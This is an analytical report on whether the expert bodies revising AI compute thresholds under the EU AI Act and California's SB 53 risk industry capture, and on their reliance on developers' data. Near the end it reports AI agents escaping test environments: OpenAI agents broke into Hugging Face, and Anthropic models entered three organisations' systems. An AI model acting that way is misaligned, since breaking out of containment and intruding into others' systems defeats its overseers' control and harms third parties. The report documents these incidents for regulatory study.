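# Capture and dependence on industry expertise in the expert bodies that revise AI thresholds

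## How AI thresholds are revised and who takes part

An AI threshold is a measurable line above which a legal duty or ban applies to an AI model, or to the company that trains it (the developer). The best-known thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, sets one ten times higher, at 10^26. Above the EU threshold, a developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

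Legislators in both places expected their thresholds to go out of date and assigned others to revisit them. Here, a revising body is any panel, agency or board that advises on or decides a change to a threshold. Its members need to know how much compute recent models took, what those models can do and what is coming next. The developers whose duties depend on the threshold hold much of that knowledge. The need for their knowledge is called expertise dependence. It creates a risk of capture, in which an industry repeatedly steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's, but a body can depend on industry knowledge without being captured. A body that keeps too far from industry may also set a worse threshold because it knows too little, and this opposite risk deserves equal weight.

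### Why a fixed number ages

Lawmakers mostly care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in because a developer can count it and can estimate it before training starts. But the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets let more companies reach a given number of operations.

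Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every year, and every developer doubles the size of its training runs every year. A capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, far below an unchanged EU threshold. Over the same three years, a mid-sized developer's largest run would grow from 2 × 10^24 operations to 1.6 × 10^25, putting it above the threshold though no closer to the leading companies than before. An unchanged threshold can therefore exclude models as capable as those that prompted it and also cover developers that nobody had in mind. Raising it would reduce the second problem but worsen the first, so people who agree that the threshold should be updated may disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

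LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as developments that undermine compute thresholds. California's definition partly addresses this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

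A legislature could amend the threshold each time, but a full legislative procedure is slow and the threshold is a small technical part of a large law. The EU legislators' stated reason for delegating, given in the Act's preamble, was that the framework should be adaptable where necessary (*Recital 173*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). As a side effect, delegation moves the argument from elected politicians to a smaller group who work from technical evidence, and whoever supplies that evidence gains influence over the result.

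### One revision in five steps

Take a body that is considering whether to move a line from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Its work falls into five steps.

1. Gather evidence. The body needs a list of the models above each candidate line, the compute behind each one and test results on what they can do. Outsiders can estimate some of this from published papers and known hardware. Exact compute figures, results for unreleased models and plans for next year's training runs are in the developers' hands, so this is where their data enters.
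2. Analyse it. Someone has to judge whether models between the two candidate lines are dangerous enough to justify the duties. That takes people who understand large training runs, and many of those people work for a developer, used to work for one or would like to. Developers' people enter here, as witnesses, advisers or former staff.
3. Draft a proposal. The draft has to settle more than a number: which operations count, whether a revenue test applies as well, when the new line takes effect. A few words on any of these can move a company across the line. Public consultation usually belongs to this step, and it gives lobbyists a text to work on.
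4. Decide. Whoever holds the legal power adopts the draft, changes it or drops it. Lobbying now goes to politicians and senior officials more than to experts, and it can come from friendly governments as well as from companies.
5. Review. Later, someone checks which models the new line caught and whether it should move again. Much of the evidence for this comes from reports that developers file because they are above the line.

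At the last step, a reviewer who relies on compliance data will tend to hear more about thresholds that are too low than about those that are too high. Developers wrongly covered by a low threshold will complain and supply figures, but if the threshold is too high, there may be no reports on the models that fall below it, which makes the error harder to see.

A single body seldom carries out all five steps. In both the EU and California, the people who advise on the threshold are different from the people who can change it.

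### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many different tasks) counts as a model "with systemic risk" if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, still has that figure.

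A provider, the Act's word for a developer, may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the 10^25 threshold. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider cannot substantiate it. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 52* contains both rules. In practice, the threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. The rules also let the Commission deal with a single misclassified model without changing the threshold, which somewhat reduces the pressure for a general revision.

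Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to change the number. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to act but judges when that duty arises. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power given by a law, and that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block. Article 51(3) sets no date or formula for changing the thresholds. It lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might call for a change. On the reasoning above, algorithmic improvements could justify a lower number and increased hardware efficiency a higher one.

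Under *Article 97*, the delegation lasts five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before it ends, which means by around the start of November 2028. The delegation then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. This process is the closest thing to a scheduled review in these provisions, but it covers the Commission's power to change the threshold rather than the threshold itself.

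Expert advice comes from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. (The United Nations has a panel with a similar name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence and set no thresholds.) According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the Scientific Panel's tasks include:

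- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks
- helping to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks
- advising on which models to classify as having systemic risk

Drafting a new threshold is not among the panel's listed tasks, although the list is open-ended and the AI Office could ask for advice on one. Article 51(3) does not mention the panel, so the Commission could amend the threshold without consulting it, or consult it and not follow its advice.

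The Commission also controls much of how the panel works. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), it sets the number of experts, up to 60, selects them after an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of the associated countries in the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members must have no job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. After consulting the chair, it may name a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research centre provide the secretariat.

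Panel members can take some initiative themselves. A simple majority can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. If three members request it, the chair may ask for a hearing with stakeholders, which could include developers. The hearing's participants and conclusions are public. The panel cannot demand anything directly from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to do so.

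Under this arrangement, a developer that wants a different threshold probably has less to gain from influencing the panel than from influencing the Commission or a national government. The panel is still worth influencing, because the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless that would reveal trade secrets or harm the Union's strategic interests, and the Commission would find it awkward to dismiss a published opinion against a change.

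The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On the same day it appointed an Advisory Forum with members from academia, civil society and industry, which gives companies a formal way to advise the Commission alongside the panel. The Commission has less capacity in-house. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Those staff have to cover enforcement as well as any analysis of where thresholds should be set.

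No draft of a new threshold from the Commission has become public, although the subject has been under discussion for more than a year. In July 2025, the Commission was preparing to brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider package to simplify EU digital law.

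In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. That summer, EU legislators amended other parts of the AI Act but did not change the threshold in Article 51.

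The panel has been working on matters other than the threshold. Its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. At their meeting of 23 November 2026, they set the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons-related risks and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold. Bengio is now a member, according to the list in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*, so at least one person on the panel has publicly backed a revision.

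Support for revising a threshold is, by itself, poor evidence of industry influence. In the European episode, two governments that wanted relief for their own companies and a scientist known for his warnings about AI risk all supported changing the threshold.

### California

Between June 2024 and September 2025, California's legislators considered several designs for revising AI thresholds. Successive designs moved this power from a board and an agency to the Attorney General, and finally back to the legislature.

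The earliest such provision was in SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of very large models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes committee amendments proposed in June 2024, under which a new Frontier Model Division, overseen by a Board of Frontier Models, could update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027. The final version of the bill dropped the division and divided the work between the board and the Government Operations Agency, a state agency. The agency was to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the compute threshold for new models and a separate one for fine-tuned models. These regulations could take effect only with the board's approval, which would have given the board a veto.

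The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* provides for nine seats. The Governor would have filled five, subject to Senate confirmation: one each for the open-source community, the AI industry, AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee two members with no specified background. Members could have served for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could have removed them at any time.

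No member, including the one in the industry seat, could have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated, either on appointment or during the term. An employee of a leading developer, with a salary and probably shares, would presumably have failed that test. The seat would more likely have gone to someone from a smaller AI company, or to someone who had left a large one and sold their shares. The drafters evidently wanted industry knowledge without current financial ties to the industry, but it is unclear how many candidates with up-to-date knowledge would have qualified.

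The agency also had to consider the compute behind models already identified as likely to cause or enable serious harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The first consideration ties the threshold to danger, a link that is weaker in the later bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that safety rules were needed but objected to a solution not based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

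The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General the power to change the definition of a "large developer". Until 2027, the term meant anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. After that, the Attorney General would define it by regulation, and the original definition would apply until a regulation was adopted. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and could not extend the law to them by regulation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), analysis for the 16 July hearing).

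The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September, lists ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition with a yearly report by the California Department of Technology, dropped the independent audits that would have been mandatory from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, a developer that the law would cover, supported it.

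This is good evidence that opposition shaped the revision clause, because it comes from the legislature's own committee rather than from a disappointed campaigner. It is weaker evidence of who asked for this particular change, because the list doesn't attribute individual items to anyone. It also doesn't establish capture, since the definition determines who faces legal duties and penalties, and a legislator could reasonably want to keep that choice in the legislature without prompting from industry. Nor is it obvious that an unchanged threshold suits developers, because more companies will cross 10^26 as training runs grow, although those with revenue of $500 million or less face only the lighter duties. A revision can now fail at more points, because a new figure needs a recommendation that somebody acts on, a bill, votes in both chambers and the Governor's signature.

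Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the Department of Technology's role as recommending updates each year on the basis of technological developments, international standards and input from many stakeholders. The recommendations cover three definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained one or started to, and a "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million, affiliates included, in the previous year. The California Department of Technology must take five things into account:

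- similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules, aligning with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as that fits the purposes of the California law
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it
- how complex it is to work out who is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

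The Attorney General's draft criteria were nearly the same, but the instruction to align with a federal definition is new. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a numerical threshold, the department's recommendation will largely have to follow it, and developers who care about California's threshold will have a reason to lobby in Washington.

The last three criteria favour simple quantities such as compute and revenue over tests of what a model can do, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The criterion of outside verification also works against dependence on developers' own figures. No criterion deals specifically with risk, which comes in only through the general purposes of SB 53. The bill's definitions are supposed to track the frontier and the well-resourced companies on it, whereas SB 1047 required the updated threshold to apply to models that posed a significant risk of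 serious harm.

According to the committee, the department's existing job is to approve and oversee the state's information technology projects. The revision clause gives it no power to demand information, so it has to rely on public sources and what people volunteered through a web form that closed on 1 June 2026. Developers send safety incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. On 7 August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the public register of agency reports, listed that due date but no filed report.

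Two of the five bodies below never received the powers that their drafters had in mind for them.

| Body | Advises or decides | Who appoints it | What it can demand from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Decides; Parliament or Council can block | National governments and the European Parliament | Information and, since August 2026, access to models |
| Scientific Panel (EU) | Advises | The Commission | Nothing directly; can ask the Commission to request information |
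| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047, vetoed) | Would have decided, by approving or refusing an agency's regulations | Governor (5), Speaker of the Assembly (2), Senate Rules Committee (2) | Nothing under the section that created it; the Attorney General could have obtained unredacted safety protocols and audit reports |
| Attorney General (SB 53, July 2025 draft) | Would have decided | California's voters | Reports of critical safety incidents |
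| California Department of Technology (SB 53 as enacted) | Advises; the legislature decides | No separate panel; a department of the state government | Nothing; input is voluntary |

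## How capture is defined and told apart from good advice

California's legislators weakened the revision clause of SB 53 after opposition that came largely from business groups. Whether that was capture depends partly on the definition, and scholars define capture differently. An economist in the 1970s would have looked for companies using the law to keep competitors out. Later writers have also looked for officials who come to think like the companies they regulate, or who cannot keep up with the documents those companies send them.

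### Regulation that an industry acquires

Most of this literature starts from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Only governments can coerce people, so a company gains a great deal if it can turn that power on its competitors. Stigler thought most industries would prefer limits on new entrants to a cash subsidy, because every new entrant would claim a share of the cash. Voters rarely stop this because each loses too little from a bad rule to follow it closely, while the companies that gain have the money and the motive to reward helpful politicians.

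Part of Stigler's evidence came from a numerical limit on the weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail journey was short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. The data fitted all three predictions, and together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rules in Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

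Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people. The same pattern of limits could therefore have served the public. That does not explain the Texas rule, because stopping at a second station does not make a truck more dangerous. They also think Stigler's language exaggerated the power of business. Companies often fight costly rules and lose, and in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the entry barriers that his theory emphasised.

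In a threshold revision, Stigler's theory would suggest looking for a large developer that asks for a low threshold, which would also cover smaller competitors. Suppose that evaluations and reports cost any covered developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $100 million. Useful rules can also weigh more heavily on small companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts economist Sam Peltzman's point that large companies bear the costs of drug-safety and banking rules more easily than small ones do, even if the rules do good on balance.

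Every covered developer might save money if the threshold rose, and small ones would gain from a revenue test. Somebody in the industry will probably benefit whatever a panel advises, so the fact that somebody benefits is very poor evidence of capture.

### What an accusation has to show

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists allege capture far too easily. For them, repeated steering toward an industry's interest counts as capture only if the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges this should do three things:

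- offer a model of the public interest
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

The model has to be "defeasible", meaning definite enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong. "The threshold should cover every AI model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon" meets this condition because someone can test AI models and find one that the threshold doesn't cover, while "The threshold should protect the public" is too vague to meet it.

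Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, but even there they find industry action and intent hard to prove. They also discuss an American limit on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied with it, and he presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public likes it. If the EU threshold is still 10^25 in 2030, that alone will not show that developers kept it there.

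An industry can also gain from weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it describes most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades. A threshold set so high that it released most developers from their duties would be an example if developers had engineered it against the public interest.

They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. A threshold that misses some dangerous models but still covers the worst of them is a case of weak capture at most, which is a reason to keep the threshold and repair the body that revises it.

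### Shared outlooks and too much paper

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators generally adopted positions that banks favoured. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, doubts that self-interest fully explains this. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, players offered more money to people the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Engstrom (2013) describes cultural capture as a creeping colonisation of ideas, whereas classic capture rests on unequal stakes and unequal ability to organise.

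Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble industry staff and mix with them, where the industry has prestige and an attractive social purpose, and where the questions are technical. Much of that describes frontier AI. Even if nobody lied or offered them a job, panel members revising a threshold might give a researcher from a famous laboratory the benefit of the doubt but deny it to a campaigner. They might also come to see slowing research as a serious error and the risk of missing a dangerous model as speculative.

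Contrary evidence may not change such an outlook. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan said at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him, and Kwak reports that policy did not change.

Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that regulators can also lose control of a decision because they receive too much information. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and senders don't have to be brief. Well-funded parties send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from one side.

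A threshold revision gives submitters plenty to write about, because the draft has to say which operations count. If 40 submissions of 100 pages each arrive on that point, an analyst who reads 30 pages an hour needs about 133 hours, more than three working weeks, to read them all before checking any claims. Wagner's argument concerns American rulemaking, so it is less certain to apply to the European Commission, or to a California department that only makes recommendations.

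Her account also conflicts with Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. She writes that information capture can defeat officials who are determined to resist it, and can happen even if nobody is trying to manipulate the system. Requiring intent makes sense when accusing particular companies. It matters less when designing a revising body, because a threshold that ends up in the wrong place by accident does as much harm as one that a company put there.

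### What AI policy experts report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts which channels of influence the AI industry was using. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in American government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The table lists the channels the experts mentioned most often, with invented examples of how each might affect a threshold.

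| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and measures get attention | 15 | Developers persuade a panel to discuss only the compute figure and leave capability tests aside |
| Advocacy: lobbying, hearings and other direct participation | 13 | A trade association asks for 10^26 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 | A developer funds studies of whether compute predicts risk |
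| Information management: sharing information selectively or withholding it | 9 | A developer submits test results for its harmless models only |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Panel members defer to a celebrated scientist from a leading laboratory |
| Media capture: influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 | A developer gives favoured reporters early access in return for friendly coverage of its proposal |

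Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, more than the entry barriers that concerned Stigler. One of them, a researcher at a European think tank, mentioned industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

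The counts show what concerned experts. Wei and colleagues did not measure whether any channel had changed a rule, so 15 mentions of agenda-setting and 7 of status do not mean that agenda-setting is twice as powerful. The interviewers also showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, which probably made some answers more likely. Lobbying is also easier to notice than deference, so experts may have been more likely to mention it.

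The interviews also show how hard it is to agree on a benchmark. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but they also mentioned innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, and each goal could lead to a different threshold.

### Captured or correctly persuaded

A panel that adopts a developer's view may have given way to pressure or status, or it may have heard a good argument. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that such causes are generally hard to separate, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes and data on social ties are hard to find. Kwak also accepts that bank regulators may have been genuinely persuaded that free financial markets served the public.

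Carpenter and Moss's work suggests four tests: a defensible benchmark for the public interest, evidence of industry action, a causal link between that action and a departure from the benchmark, and a pattern across several revisions. The tests could be applied to an invented panel that advises raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations after three developers testify that models between the two thresholds are harmless. Forty models exceed the old threshold and 12 exceed the new one.

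Before the hearing, the panel publishes its benchmark, which is that the threshold should cover every model that fails a specified danger test and no others. Independent testers later find that ten of the 40 models fail the test. The old threshold covered all ten, along with 30 harmless models. The new one covers eight of the ten and four harmless models. The increase therefore exempts 26 harmless models but misses two dangerous ones, so it was a mistake if missing a dangerous model is more than 13 times as bad as covering a harmless one. Reasonable people could disagree about that ratio, so the panel ought to state it in advance.

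If the increase was right by the panel's own ratio, the developers did not capture the panel, however hard they lobbied. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict, and in this case the two interests would coincide. Critics should also judge the panel on what it could have known at the time, because a sound decision can turn out badly.

Suppose instead that the panel had put the ratio at 50, which would make the increase a mistake. The testimony on record shows that industry acted, but good advice also arrives as testimony. Stronger evidence of capture would be that one developer had already seen a model in the disputed range fail the danger test and had left that result out. If all three developers had handed over everything they had, the panel would have made an honest error with their help, and the case would not meet Carpenter and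 Moss's condition of intent.

Whether the testimony caused the error depends on what the panel would have advised without it, and dated drafts are the best evidence of that. Suppose a draft from before the hearing already proposed 5 × 10^25. The panel would have missed both models anyway if they lie below that figure. If both lie above it, the testimony is a plausible cause of the whole error, particularly if the panel did not check the developers' claims against any other source.

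One revision cannot establish a pattern, so a test for capture should count the mistakes that favour the industry across several revisions. Agreement with the industry is a bad measure, because well-informed witnesses should often persuade the panel. Even four mistakes in a row in developers' favour would leave some doubt, since a panel equally likely to err in either direction would produce that run one time in 16. Such a record would also take many years to build up.

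From this single case, an observer could establish at most that a developer withheld evidence and thereby caused a bad recommendation. That would not establish capture, but it would justify changing how the panel gathers evidence, because a safeguard can reasonably require less proof than an accusation. Kwak makes a similar argument about cultural capture, that regulators who guard only against provable motives leave other channels of influence open.

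### Influence from other quarters

The same tests apply to groups other than the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss say that their definition could cover any interest, and mention unions and activists who value safety or the environment more than the public does. Stigler's truck limits are another example, because they benefited the railroads but regulated only trucks.

A government could press for a threshold just above the largest model of the domestic company it most wants to succeed. France and Germany asked for a higher EU threshold to help local firms, although they may well have believed this was also good for the public. A philanthropic funder could pay for much of the research a panel reads, and for the earlier jobs of some of the panel's staff. An advocacy group could campaign for a threshold far below the point at which tests find any danger.

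Shared outlooks can favour these groups as easily as they favour companies. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. A panel mostly of AI safety researchers might be slow to question a threshold that is too low, and a panel of former developers might be slow to question one that is too high.

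An advocacy group that fears dangerous models and a large developer that wants its smaller rivals regulated may ask for the same low threshold, which would make it hard to tell which of them influenced the panel. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some that companies have made in the AI debate. A start-up that would be regulated under a lower threshold has an obvious reason to say that its larger rivals wrote it, and its claim needs the same proof as a campaigner's.

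## Reliance on developers for data and model access

A panel can discover that a developer omitted a bad test result only if it has another way to learn about the test. That depends on who else holds the evidence and whether anyone can make them hand it over.

### Who holds the evidence

The table lists the main evidence needed to revise a compute threshold and compares what the European Commission and the California Department of Technology can get from developers. The Commission decides on the EU threshold, while the Department only advises on California's.

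| Evidence | Who holds it | European Commission | California Department of Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders can estimate it | Developers must notify it of their most advanced models, and it can demand more | Can only ask |
| Evaluation results | The developer and any outside testers it lets in | Can demand them | Can only ask; summaries of some risk assessments go to another agency |
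| Incident records | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Developers must report serious incidents, and it can demand more | Can only ask; incident reports go to another agency |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer | Can demand access to models, but lawyers dispute whether this covers models still in testing | None |

The Commission's position improved a good deal in August 2026, when it became able to enforce duties that developers had already had under the AI Act for a year. Until then, the AI Office relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. In March, an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger developers' models are usually the ones a revision most needs to cover.

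Since 2 August, refusing a Commission request for information has been an offence in its own right, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, The Next Web reported. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

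As Mondaq describes them, these powers cover the documents and information needed to show that a developer is complying with the Act. A developer could therefore object that a question asked only to help revise a threshold has nothing to do with its compliance. That objection may not matter much in practice, because many of the useful figures should already be in the compliance documents, but it could matter for questions about next year's training plans.

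Unreleased models are even harder to access. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if courts accept this reading, it helps only after something has gone wrong, and gives a revising body no access to a well-contained model that a developer plans to release in six months.

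Duties to report incidents also leave out a lot. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the rules. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois, which use essentially the same definition, will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires a report. No case of an AI agent breaking out of a test environment has clearly met the states' definition. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" arguably misses these cases too, since they caused no deaths, serious property damage or disruption to critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

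Some evidence exists outside the developers' control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx, so it had its own records of the incident. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge of a developer, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about that model's developer (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). An insider could tell the Commission that a test exists, which is often the hardest thing for an outsider to find out.

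### How the Scientific Panel gets data

The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out how the Scientific Panel, which only advises, can get information from a developer through the Commission.

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors for a task.
2. The rapporteur writes a request. It has to show that the rapporteur could not do the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
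3. At least a third of the panel authorises the request, which means 20 of the 60 members.
4. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, but the two weeks start only when it considers the request complete, and it can ask for more justification.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request to the developer. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly on requests and decisions to the European AI Board, where member states sit.
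6. The developer answers the Commission, not the panel.
7. The rapporteur signs a declaration on how the panel will use the information and describes how it will stay confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk. If it grants access, only the rapporteur and the contributors see the information, for a limited time.

Developers have good reasons to want limits on who sees the information they provide. Exact compute figures and test results for an unreleased model would be valuable to a competitor, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. A developer who trusts these limits may also answer questions more fully.

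The restrictions have drawbacks for a threshold revision. If the panel issued an opinion based on the data, up to 57 of its members would be relying on the other three for what the data showed, and could question the analysis but not repeat it. The requirement to ask for no more than necessary is also hard to meet without knowing what the developer has. A rapporteur can justify asking for the results of a particular biological weapons test only after finding out that the developer ran it.

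Members may start work on their own initiative, but only a rapporteur can make a request, and the Commission chooses the rapporteurs. Members who wanted compute data to argue for a new threshold, against the Commission's wishes, might therefore never reach a vote. But these requests have a broader purpose than the Commission's ordinary ones, because they serve the panel's tasks, which include advising on which models to classify as having systemic risk. They could therefore be a better legal basis for collecting evidence about a threshold.

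### The requests of autumn 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that those on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. These covered security, the use of outside experts to test models, and monitoring after release.

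Anthropic found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted by Euronews. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays Euronews' account in *'AI must remain under human direction'* without having verified it.

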